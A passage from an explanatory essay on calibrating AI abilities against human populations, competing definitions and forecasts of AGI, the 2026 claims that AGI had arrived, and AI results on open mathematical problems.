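| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
| 9.9 | 1 in 8 billion | 1 |

A machine that can do level 5 tasks but not level 6 ones ranks roughly among the 80,000 best people in the world at the ability being tested. On the table's scale, "superhuman" could naturally begin at about level 10, where nobody alive would be expected to succeed.

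Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so the researchers had to estimate how it would do. They began with questions with known success rates from five sources, including PISA and TIMSS, two international tests for schoolchildren; ICAR, a public set of cognitive tests; and a short reasoning test from the health study UK Biobank. For each question, they gave a language model the wording, the answer, the success rate and a description of the people who had taken the test. They then asked it to estimate what share of the world's population would succeed, allowing for factors such as age, schooling, health and how much adults forget after leaving school.

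For example, suppose 60% of the 15-year-olds in a PISA sample solve a problem. With $B=10$, the problem's level for that group is $-\log_{10}0.6\approx0.22$. If the language model estimates that only 30% of the world's population would solve it, its level rises to 0.52.

The researchers checked this method where they already knew the answer. They gave language models the results of one subgroup, such as the younger participants, and asked them to predict the results for everyone who had taken the same test. On ICAR, the best model was wrong by 3 percentage points on average. Using the subgroup's results unadjusted gave an error of about 7 points. On TIMSS, however, the models were wrong by 12 to 16 points, and their estimates had a correlation of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the true rates, lower than the correlation of about 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup results.

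Even the good result on ICAR covers only extrapolation from some test-takers to all test-takers. Extrapolating to people who never take such tests is a much larger step, and the researchers found that errors grew with cultural distance. I would treat the world-population figures as informed guesses for now.

Calibration did reveal a problem with the original scales. Before this work, a set of written rubrics rated each question from 0 to 5 on 18 kinds of demand, on the assumption that each step made success about ten times rarer. When Romero and colleagues fitted $B$ to their estimates, they got about 5.1 for knowledge and 32 for "volume", which is roughly how much material a task involves. Level 3 would then mean

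$$5.1^3\approx130\qquad\text{and}\qquad32^3\approx33{,}000,$$

or one person in 130 for knowledge and one in 33,000 for volume. A machine at level 3 on both rubrics looks evenly balanced but is far more unusual in one than in the other. For comprehension, $B$ came out at about 1, which means that questions with higher ratings were hardly any more difficult for people.

The highest levels are the hardest to calibrate. A test of 1,000 people can directly measure levels up to about 3, because a success rarer than one in 1,000 may not appear in the sample. Level 6 would require testing about a million people. School tests therefore calibrate the levels that the best models passed some time ago, while the levels that would show how far those models are ahead of most people are still extrapolated.

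### Which people, and what they may use

Most tests have a much smaller human sample than these. In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from studies of AI models. According to Romero and colleagues, many researchers who collect such baselines use small samples of whoever is easy to recruit, give people and models different sets of questions, or leave out any measure of uncertainty.

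Leaving out the uncertainty in a human average can make a guess look like a finding. If ten volunteers average 70% on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average of the population they came from runs from about 59% to 81%. A machine that scores 78% beats the volunteers' average but may not beat the population's.

The contrast between average people and experts is clearest when both have taken the same test. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level science questions. According to the leaderboard site CodeSOTA, specialists score about 65% on questions in their own field, while experts from other fields score 34%. Both groups are highly educated, but a model that scored 50% would be superhuman compared with the non-specialists and subhuman compared with the specialists. The choice of group affects the verdict only when a model scores between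 the two, and by April 2026 the best model had reached 91.9%.

*Motivation* matters too. Suppose that attentive people score 70% on a test with four options per question, but a fifth of the paid volunteers click at random to finish quickly. The average falls to

$$0.8\times70\%+0.2\times25\%=61\%,$$

so a model with 65% beats the volunteers as a group but loses to those who were trying. Payment can also reward the wrong thing, as it did when ARC Prize's testers earned nothing extra for saving moves.

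A 2025 Microsoft study of medical diagnosis tested doctors without their usual tools. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into a step-by-step exercise. The doctor or machine begins with a short description of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before naming a disease. Microsoft's system, which used OpenAI's o3, was right 80% of the time, and 85.5% at its most accurate setting. Practising doctors from the United States and Britain, working without colleagues, textbooks, search engines or AI, averaged 20%.

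Microsoft had a good reason to ban searching, since the journal had already published the answers. But the ban means that the study compared a machine with generalists who lacked their normal aids, on cases that a hospital would usually pass to specialists. Letting the doctors confer might not have been enough to close the gap. If five doctors each have an independent 20% chance of finding the right diagnosis, the chance that at least one of them does is

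$$1-0.8^5\approx67\%,$$

which is still below 80%, even if the group always recognises the right answer when somebody suggests it. Specialists with reference books might have done far better. The result is good evidence that the system beat unaided generalists at rare and difficult cases, and weak evidence about how it would compare with a hospital.

A group's pooled answer is usually harder for a model to beat than its members' individual answers. In ForecastBench, a test from the Forecasting Research Institute, people and models estimate the probability of future events. The test uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If one person gives an event a 60% chance, another gives it 100%, and it happens, their scores are 0.16 and 0, which average 0.08.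 Their average forecast of 80% scores 0.04.

In October 2025, GPT-4.5 was the best model on ForecastBench, with a score of 0.101 (lower is better). Models had already overtaken the general public, but they still trailed superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, who scored 0.081. The superforecasters' score came from the median forecast of a group, so GPT-4.5 may well have been better than some of them individually. The trend line from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, showed models matching superforecasters in about November 2026, so the 2025 gap is a poor guide to the newest models.

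Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, object to contests between lone people and lone machines. They say researchers conventionally consider a problem solved once a machine alone beats a human baseline, which steers developers towards replacing people. They would rather measure how much more a person can achieve with the machine's help. In one study they cite, people and AI together assessed systematic reviews of medical research with 89% to 96% accuracy, better than either did alone. With the fake hotel reviews, by contrast, people made the machine's results worse. Kulveit and colleagues would keep solo tests for quick screening, because recruiting people for every new model is slow and expensive. The competition threshold, though, requires testing the team, since only that can show when human help has stopped adding anything.

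### Is "human-level" only a social comparison?

Majumdar calls "human-level" a sociological comparison that cannot define AGI, because so much depends on which people are chosen. Majumdar also argues that the human standard would be wrong even if everybody agreed on a representative person, because people are not general problem-solvers in any formal sense. We fail at long sums that are trivial for a calculator, and we understand hints and half-finished sentences because we grew up among people who use them. Our abilities suit the surroundings we learned them in, so a machine could match them without having general intelligence.

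Romero and colleagues reply to the first objection by noting that many units of measurement began with an arbitrary or human choice. The metre was originally a ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, and James Watt used the horsepower to compare steam engines with horses. Power is still a property of the engine, and engineers can state it in horsepower even for engines more powerful than any horse. Similarly, one could measure a table using the average length of a human foot as the unit.

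This reply seems right but incomplete. Once a tester has specified the population, the ability and the conditions, the claim that a machine can solve tasks that only one person in 1,000 can solve is either true or false. Similarly, being taller than most adults in Sweden is a fact about a person's height, even though it compares that person with others. The tester also needs to specify the date, because people's abilities change with their schooling and tools. Majumdar's complaint still applies to the phrase "human-level" when it is used without these details.

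Ten horsepower will lift the same load whether it comes from horses or an engine. The comparison with levels of ability holds only if the tasks that few people can do are also hard for machines, in roughly the same order. Romero and colleagues cite evidence that the errors of people and language models are correlated on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams. The evidence is less encouraging for tasks that involve pictures.

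Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, collected 544 prompts that are straightforward for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single attempts. When they had to get all four prompts in a closely related family right, their average fell to 85.8%. Occasional slips would account for most of that drop, since a person who is right 97% of the time would get four in a row only $0.97^4\approx89\%$ of the time. Across the 18 models in the study, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning time helped much less with these than with text.

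Counting the mugs would be near level 0 on a scale for the whole of humanity, yet some of the models that miscount them can do mathematics far above level 3. Separate scales for vision and mathematics would remove this mismatch. A machine's level on either scale would still be misleading if it could do the hard tasks but not the easy ones. Testers can detect this only by including tasks that seem too easy to be worth testing.

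## Forecasting questions and the 2026 claims that AGI has arrived

Before a machine's rank among people can show whether AGI has arrived, somebody has to decide which rank on which tasks is high enough. Forecasters, two people who made a bet, and two companies that signed a contract have all tried to decide this years in advance, so that nobody can adjust the standard after seeing the result. In September 2026, senior executives at OpenAI and Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived without naming any standard.

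### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where people forecast future events. Two of its questions concern the date of the first AGI, and each has four conditions. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) has conditions that a typical college-educated person could meet. The other question, about "general AI", has harder conditions that only some people could meet.

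| Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver prize | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | Average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues |
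| Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks, with one answer each |
| Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car from ordinary instructions, using suitable robot hardware |

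To answer a Winograd question, the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, "it" is the trophy.

A single "unified" system must meet all four listed conditions. For general AI, this means the system could, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress while building the car. The requirement rules out a machine like MIRI's imaginary Kludge AI, which engineers build by combining narrow programs.

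Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the harder question on another forecasting site, can resolve in three ways. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets every condition, a system's developers can state confidently and credibly that it would meet them, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts can vote that it does. The second way gives developers a good deal of power over the result, although a general announcement of AGI would not be enough.

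Between late October 2025 and November 2026, the forecast wait for general AI fell from over seven and a half years to under three and a half. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* gives the estimated arrival date as June 2033 in late October 2025 and September 2032 in March 2026. By November 2026, the estimate on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 15 April 2030.

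### How conditions go out of date

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, said that three of the four conditions for weakly general AI had been met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd questions and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. But those are three different models, and the question requires a single system that meets all four conditions.

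The first condition also refers to the Loebner Prize, a contest that no longer exists, so whether GPT-4.5 would have won it is a matter of opinion. GPT-4.5 convinced interrogators that it was human in 73% of games, but those games lasted five minutes, while judges in the later Loebner contests had 25 minutes.

Even if a model gets full marks, the SAT condition is hard to check because companies seldom reveal what their training data contain. Leading models are trained on so much of the web that the data very probably include more than ten SAT exams.

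The Atari condition could remain open long after some model is able to meet it, because a company gains little by showing that its newest model can explore a 1984 game under these exact rules. This may partly explain why the forecast date for weakly general AI moved later, even though the date for the harder question moved earlier. Longterm Wiki recorded the forecast for weakly general AI as 17 October 2027 in late October 2025 and 11 April 2028 in the spring of 2026.

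The conditions for general AI have problems too. The copy on Manifold requires at least 75% in every subject of the exam questions as well as an average of 90%, but by March 2026 the requirement for each subject had gone from the original. The set covers 57 subjects. A machine that scored 91% in 56 of them and 40% in the last would average

$$\frac{56\times91+40}{57}\approx90.1\%,$$

so it would pass under the newer wording and fail under the older one. The exam questions and the programming tasks have also been public for years. A high score meant more when they were new than it does now, because a recent model may have seen the answers in training.

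The two-hour Turing test has no stated pass mark, and Metaculus's administrators judge whether a particular test was good enough. A judge could also expose many chatbots, however well they can imitate a person, by asking for something their developers have taught them to refuse. Another Metaculus question addresses some of these problems by requiring all the judges and human contestants to be experts on AI's weaknesses. The machine passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human contestants.

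The requirement to assemble a model car probably affects the forecast date more than any other condition. A system that could do all the world's office work but couldn't assemble the car would not count as general AI on Metaculus, even though it would transform the economy. The 2030 estimate is therefore not a forecast of when AI will match people at intellectual work.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

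On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage bet on a longer and more varied list of tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. Marcus is a well-known critic of language models, and Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They excluded physical tasks so that the bet would not depend on progress in robotics. They say that ordinary adults could do four of the tasks, that two are work for experts, and that four are at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. The list below apparently follows that order.

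| Who might do it | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists; do much the same with a new novel; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
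| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check |

Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. The first two groups contain only six tasks, so a machine must also do at least two of the last four. Even if it can convert proofs, it must still write a Pulitzer-calibre book or an Oscar-calibre screenplay, or make a Nobel-calibre discovery, and hardly anyone can do any of these. Marcus and Brundage agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, which seems right. But a machine could match an ordinary adult on every task and still fall well short of eight.

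The stakes were $2,000 from Marcus against $20,000 from Brundage, payable to charity. In an ordinary bet at those odds, Brundage would break even with a probability $p$ of winning such that

$$2{,}000\,p=20{,}000\,(1-p),\qquad p\approx0.91.$$

However, both men promised to donate their stakes whoever won, so the result only determines who picks the charities. The odds still show how confident Brundage was willing to appear.

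Some tasks may never have been tried, so judges whom both men accept will decide whether AI *could* do each task with modest resources, roughly a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. A system may be tailored somewhat to each task, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

Marcus and Brundage have also amended two of the tasks. The biographies must now match the length and quality of obituaries in the New York Times. The mathematical task originally covered arbitrary proofs. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, they narrowed it to 20 papers from different fields that rely mainly on results already in libraries of formal mathematics. The machine must convert all 20. If it succeeded with each paper 97% of the time, independently, it would pass only $0.97^{20}\approx54\%$ of the time, so the softer version is still demanding.

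In early 2025, forecasters answering Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus predicted that no single system would do more than four of the bet's tasks by the end of 2025. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them.

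New evidence on two of the tasks appeared that week. Astra needed fewer moves than people to learn almost every level of ARC Prize's unfamiliar games, though these games are far smaller than commercial ones. Within days, OpenAI announced that Astra had put a new proof about the Navier–Stokes equations into a form that software could check. One proof falls short of 20 papers, but it makes Marcus's count of zero look less certain than when Marcus wrote it.

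### A contract that depended on AGI

For several years, a definition of AGI also had direct financial consequences, because a contract clause said Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces this clause to July 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies".

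The phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter is too vague to settle such a question. In 2023 the companies reportedly agreed on a more concrete criterion, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

This figure is easier to check than general intelligence but has little to do with it. The clause made AGI depend partly on how many competitors OpenAI had. If five companies sold equally capable systems that could do any office job, competition could push the price close to the cost of running them, and none of the companies might ever earn $100 billion. The only seller of a much narrower product, such as a system for designing medicines, might earn that much within a few years.

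According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could declare that it had reached AGI, although it stood to gain from the declaration and Microsoft stood to lose. In October 2025, the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration (OpenAI, 2025). The decision also became much less important, because Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, even those developed after AGI. A positive verdict would still end Microsoft's exclusive rights and OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments. It would also end Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods, which would otherwise expire in 2030.

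In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. Two months later they removed most of the terms that depended on that definition and process. OpenAI (2026) presented the new agreement as more predictable. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft says OpenAI's payments to it will continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the news site The Verge both took those words to mean that the AGI clause had ended.

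If OpenAI had declared AGI in 2024, Microsoft could have lost rights worth billions of dollars, so it would have had a strong reason to dispute the claim. By September 2026, OpenAI's president could say that AGI was here without affecting payments between the two companies.

### The argument in *Nature*

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary published in *Nature* in February 2026, makes the most careful public case that AGI already exists. It was written by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist and computer scientist Leon Bergen, and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. They begin with a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.

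They offer no single decisive test. They argue that people clearly have general intelligence and pocket calculators clearly lack it, but that any exact boundary between the two would be arbitrary. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on a philosophy website, quotes their view that we infer other people's understanding "from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving", without looking inside their heads, and that evidence about a machine should accumulate in the same way.

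Philosophers call this kind of reasoning *inference to the best explanation*. A doctor whose patient has a rash, a fever and a recent trip to the tropics infers the disease that best explains all three. Chen and colleagues likewise think that general intelligence best explains the range of things language models can do. They sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for UC San Diego.

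| Tier | What a system must show | Met by early 2026, in their view? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert level | Gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman level | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not needed for general intelligence |

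Chen and colleagues argue that it is unfair to require machines to reach the third tier, since few people do. They also argue that we credit individuals with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we already have for language models.

They answer other objections in the same way, by looking for a person or an imaginary being that has the supposed defect and is still intelligent. Models state falsehoods confidently, but people have false memories. Models have no bodies, but we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio. Models do not act until someone gives them a task, but neither would an Oracle of Delphi that answered correctly whenever anyone consulted it. Models need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as an equally strong player who learned in a year.

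The last reply rejects Chollet's idea that intelligence *is* efficiency in learning. The disagreement is about what to measure, so no new result from a language model could resolve it.

Commenters on Daily Nous found weaknesses in some of the other replies. Daniel Story pointed out that if AGI means being able to do almost all the cognitive tasks people can, and some of those tasks involve controlling a body, then the alien on the radio is intelligent but lacks AGI. Will Conner thought the comparison with the oracle was much too quick, because many people believe that general intelligence requires forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursuing them.

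### Are people and language models comparable black boxes?

In the same discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised the more basic objection that an inference to the best explanation should use all the available information, including how the thing was made. A glance is normally enough to identify a piece of fruit in a grocer's shop, but not if we know that many people have been working hard to produce convincing fakes.

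Probability theory shows where the disagreement lies. Let $I$ mean that a system is intelligent and $B$ that it behaves as language models do. Then

$$\frac{P(I\mid B)}{P(\text{not }I\mid B)}=\frac{P(B\mid I)}{P(B\mid \text{not }I)}\times\frac{P(I)}{P(\text{not }I)}.$$

Suppose someone starts with even odds that a system is intelligent and is sure that an intelligent system would behave this way. The behaviour raises the odds to 100 to 1 if only one unintelligent system in a hundred would do the same, but only to 2 to 1 if half would. Chen and colleagues in effect accept something like the one-in-a-hundred figure. Maudlin thinks training on an enormous amount of human writing could produce the behaviour without intelligence, which would make it weak evidence. When another commenter asked whether any performance could be good enough, Maudlin said that output alone never would be, and cited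 a conceivable machine that looks up every answer.

Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as two black boxes and compare their outputs. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) replies that only the human mind is a black box, because nobody fully understands how it works. Engineers built language models to predict text and know their operating principles, so Vannacci argues that statistical prediction already explains what the models do. On this view, establishing AGI would require finding behaviour that statistical prediction could not explain.

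That standard seems impossible to meet. A machine's mechanism will account for anything it does, however brilliant, and presumably the same is true of a brain. Knowing a model's training goal is also very different from knowing how it solves a particular problem. Evolution favoured organisms that left descendants, but this does not explain how a mathematician finds a proof. Bergen, one of the four authors, told UC San Diego that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

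Vannacci and Maudlin are right that how a system came about is relevant evidence, but what it is evidence for depends on what AGI means. Their objection is serious if AGI means having a mind like ours. But if it means being able to do a wide range of tasks about as well as people, then a machine that really can do them has AGI, however it works. The mechanism would then matter mainly as a clue to how the machine will behave on untested tasks.

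### Does success on tests show generality?

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus focus mainly on those untested tasks in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including new ones. Most benchmarks isolate a narrow skill under tidy conditions, so even a long list of good scores may show little about how a model performs when conditions change. Companies also have strong financial reasons to train their models on the tests or on very similar material.

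They compare this with a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could do it with pictures they had never seen, yet nobody would conclude that they could reason flexibly about people. In a more recent study, language models and human evaluators rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdict. A test that compared only the verdicts would have missed that, when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, whereas the models gave firm answers.

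This is a better objection than Vannacci's because someone could test it. If the models' judgement is worse than it looks, they should fail more often than people do when the task changes slightly. One study that Marcus and the other two cite tested this kind of change with medical questions. The models stayed accurate when the researchers removed information that the questions seemed to need, but small changes to the questions made their answers unstable.

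Some of their other evidence was weak or soon became outdated. They argue that general intelligence would have had more economic effect by now, and cite an estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That estimate is a forecast from 2025, and companies can take years to reorganise around a technology that already works. They also describe models as struggling with long tasks, although METR's longest time horizon is now 27 hours. They play down AI's mathematical results as quick recombinations of existing techniques, but later results are much harder to dismiss that way.

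They are also slightly unfair to Chen and colleagues in presenting the Turing test as a main support for the argument, since it is only the lowest of the three tiers. But the expert tier relies heavily on olympiads and exam-like problems, which have clear questions and definite answers. "Competent creative and practical reasoning" is the part closest to everyday work and the hardest to score.

### September 2026

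OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a briefing for journalists, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he expected people to look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. He told the newsletter Stratechery, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, then wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived".

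Neither of them gave a definition or named a test. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) interprets Brockman's remark about an era as a historical claim, like saying that the first smartphone began the smartphone era even though it lacked most features of today's phones. On this reading, Brockman was predicting how people will later describe 2026, not reporting that Astra had passed any test. That is probably the fairest interpretation of the briefing, though not of "we're there" or of Huang's statement.

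OpenAI's own charter would have been an obvious standard. But according to EconoTimes (2026), OpenAI reported no result for Astra on its GDPval test of professional work, and gave no human baseline for the work scores it did report. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term".

Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that it would be amazing if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities, and that he expected researchers to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to another of OpenAI's phrases, "generally smarter than humans", because it doesn't specify which humans, at what, or with what tools. Walsh's objection allows for a machine that would count as AGI, while Johnson's implies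 that nobody can judge any machine until the term has a stable definition.

On 10 September, the AGI Society published a comparison of Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed. The society found no generally accepted test for AGI. The tests it lists go back to Turing's game and include Nilsson's employment test and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test, in which a robot must enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee. Only some of the evidence the society collected comes from Astra itself.

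| Evidence | System it comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Astra, tested by ARC Prize | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | Astra, reported by OpenAI | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | Astra, reported by OpenAI | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | Astra, reported by OpenAI | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions), with tools | Astra | 57.2% |
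| Turing's imitation game | Earlier GPT models | Evidence from those models only |
| Lovelace Test (creating something its designers can't explain) | Earlier GPT models | Evidence from those models only |
| Navier–Stokes proof | A stronger, unreleased OpenAI model | Astra formalised and verified the proof |

Astra's score on FrontierMath is far beyond what most mathematicians could achieve across so many fields. Its scores on computer use and command-line work are much lower, but without human scores on the same tasks, we can't tell whether they are above or below human level.

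### Why the verdicts differ

Much of the disagreement over Astra comes from *different definitions*. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a framework from June for judging such claims, tries to make this visible. It rates a definition as low, partial or high on each of five criteria:

- whether it leads to a test whose outcome competent people would agree on;
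- whether it requires breadth across different domains;
- whether it states if the system must set its own goals;
- whether it specifies who or what the comparison is with;
- whether the rule keeps the same meaning over time.

Aguilera Briones does not add up the ratings, since a total would hide the reasons for disagreement. He then uses the framework to check a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against several types of definition. The claim held only under definitions based purely on task performance, and failed under Hendrycks's ten abilities, DeepMind's levels and Chollet's efficiency of learning. The result under economic definitions was inconclusive without evidence that machines were replacing workers.

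Those verdicts are based on evidence from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry on the second version of ARC-AGI scored 24%. Astra's results on the third version could well change the verdict under Chollet's definition. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so it isn't clear that other people would give the same ratings. The framework is more useful as a list of questions to ask about a claim than as a source of answers.

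Verdicts also differ because people borrow evidence from other systems. If a definition has four tests and each of four models passes a different three, every test has been passed, but no model has passed them all. Mollick's count for the Metaculus question combined three models in this way, and anyone who cites the Navier–Stokes proof as evidence that Astra is AGI credits it with another model's discovery. Borrowing is fairly safe when newer models keep all the abilities of older ones, as they usually do in mathematics. It is riskier with the Turing test, because a more capable model need not be better at seeming human, so a result for GPT-4.5 with a carefully written persona is weak evidence about Astra.

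The third problem is that *the claimants choose the test*. Aguilera Briones addresses this with a separate audit, which records who wrote the criterion, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether anyone can appeal and who may change the rule. The cases differ a great deal in who wrote the criterion and who certifies the verdict.

| Case | Who wrote the test | Who decides on a pass |
|---|---|---|
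| General AI on Metaculus | A forecaster, years in advance | Depends on a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers or a committee's vote |
| Marcus–Brundage bet | A sceptic, with an optimist's agreement | Judges whom both accept |
| OpenAI–Microsoft contract before October 2025 | The two companies | OpenAI |
| *Nature* commentary | Its four authors | The same authors |
| Brockman and Huang | Nobody | Brockman and Huang |

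Brockman's company sells Astra, and Huang's sells the chips that AI companies need. Aguilera Briones adds that such an interest does not make a claim false. But it makes it more important that others can check the claim, and nobody can check whether a system has passed an unnamed test. Sceptics can also choose a test that suits them. Walsh looks for one thing that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. That search would probably succeed with almost any machine whose abilities differ from ours, including one that could do most people's jobs.

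AGI has a vague boundary, much as a mountain region does. Two people driving from the coast towards the mountains may agree on their altitude and the road ahead but disagree about whether they have reached "the mountains" yet. Neither has to be confused, and a more accurate altimeter would not settle the argument, but they will eventually agree if they keep driving. Most people would not have called the chatbots of 2023 AGI, but by late 2026 a growing number would call Astra AGI.

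The comparison fits AI imperfectly because a driver on a road into the mountains gets further into them wherever people draw the boundary. A machine with uneven abilities, such as a model that can do research mathematics but can't assemble a toy car, can be well inside AGI by one definition and far outside it by another. Saying which definitions a system satisfies is therefore more informative than saying it is close to AGI. Bets, contracts and laws still need a yes or a no, so whoever writes them has to draw an arbitrary line in advance and accept that it will put some machines on what later looks like the wrong side.

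## Open problems in mathematics: results no person had reached

Most tests of AI have a maximum score, so they can't measure ability beyond it. Mathematics avoids this limit because it has problems nobody has solved and a reliable way to check solutions. In 2026 AI systems settled several of the most famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis.

### Contests with a maximum score

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In 2025 a general-purpose model from OpenAI scored 35 out of 42. In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their systems had scored 100%, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). According to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (2026), seven of the 666 human contestants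 also had perfect scores. Because 42 is the maximum, a machine slightly better than those seven students would get the same score as one that could solve problems far beyond any of them.

The Decoder reported that OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 final of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the top programming contest for universities, while the best human team solved 11. Because the system solved every problem, the result doesn't show how many more it could have solved.

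Making the questions in an ordinary exam harder would help only for a while, because examiners need to know the answers and so can't include questions that nobody can answer. Open problems, which people have tried and failed to solve, remove that limit.

AI systems began to solve well-known open problems in mathematics in 2026. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Larger results followed in the autumn. One, on multiplying matrices, is easy to compare with the human record because that record was a number.

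### How fast can anyone multiply matrices?

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying matrices is one of the most common operations in computing. Each entry in the product of two $n\times n$ matrices combines a row of the first with a column of the second, which takes $n$ multiplications. The product has $n^2$ entries, so the ordinary method needs $n^3$ multiplications.

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply $2\times2$ matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The method also works when the entries are themselves blocks of numbers, so one can split a large matrix into four blocks, split each block again, and so on. If $n=2^k$, the number of multiplications falls from $8^k=n^3$ to

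$$7^k=n^{\log_2 7}\approx n^{2.81}.$$

The *exponent of matrix multiplication*, $\omega$, is the lowest power of $n$ that any method for multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices can approach. It must be at least 2, because writing down the answer takes $n^2$ steps. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

| Date | Best known upper limit on $\omega$ | $n^{\omega}$ for $n=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
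| Before 1969 | 3 | 1 billion |
| 1969 | 2.81 | 264 million |
| Early 2026 | 2.371177 | 13 million |
| September 2026 | 2.258 | 5.9 million |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | 5.6 million |

The last two rows are OpenAI's. The right-hand column leaves out constant factors, which are large enough to make the newest methods impractical on real computers.

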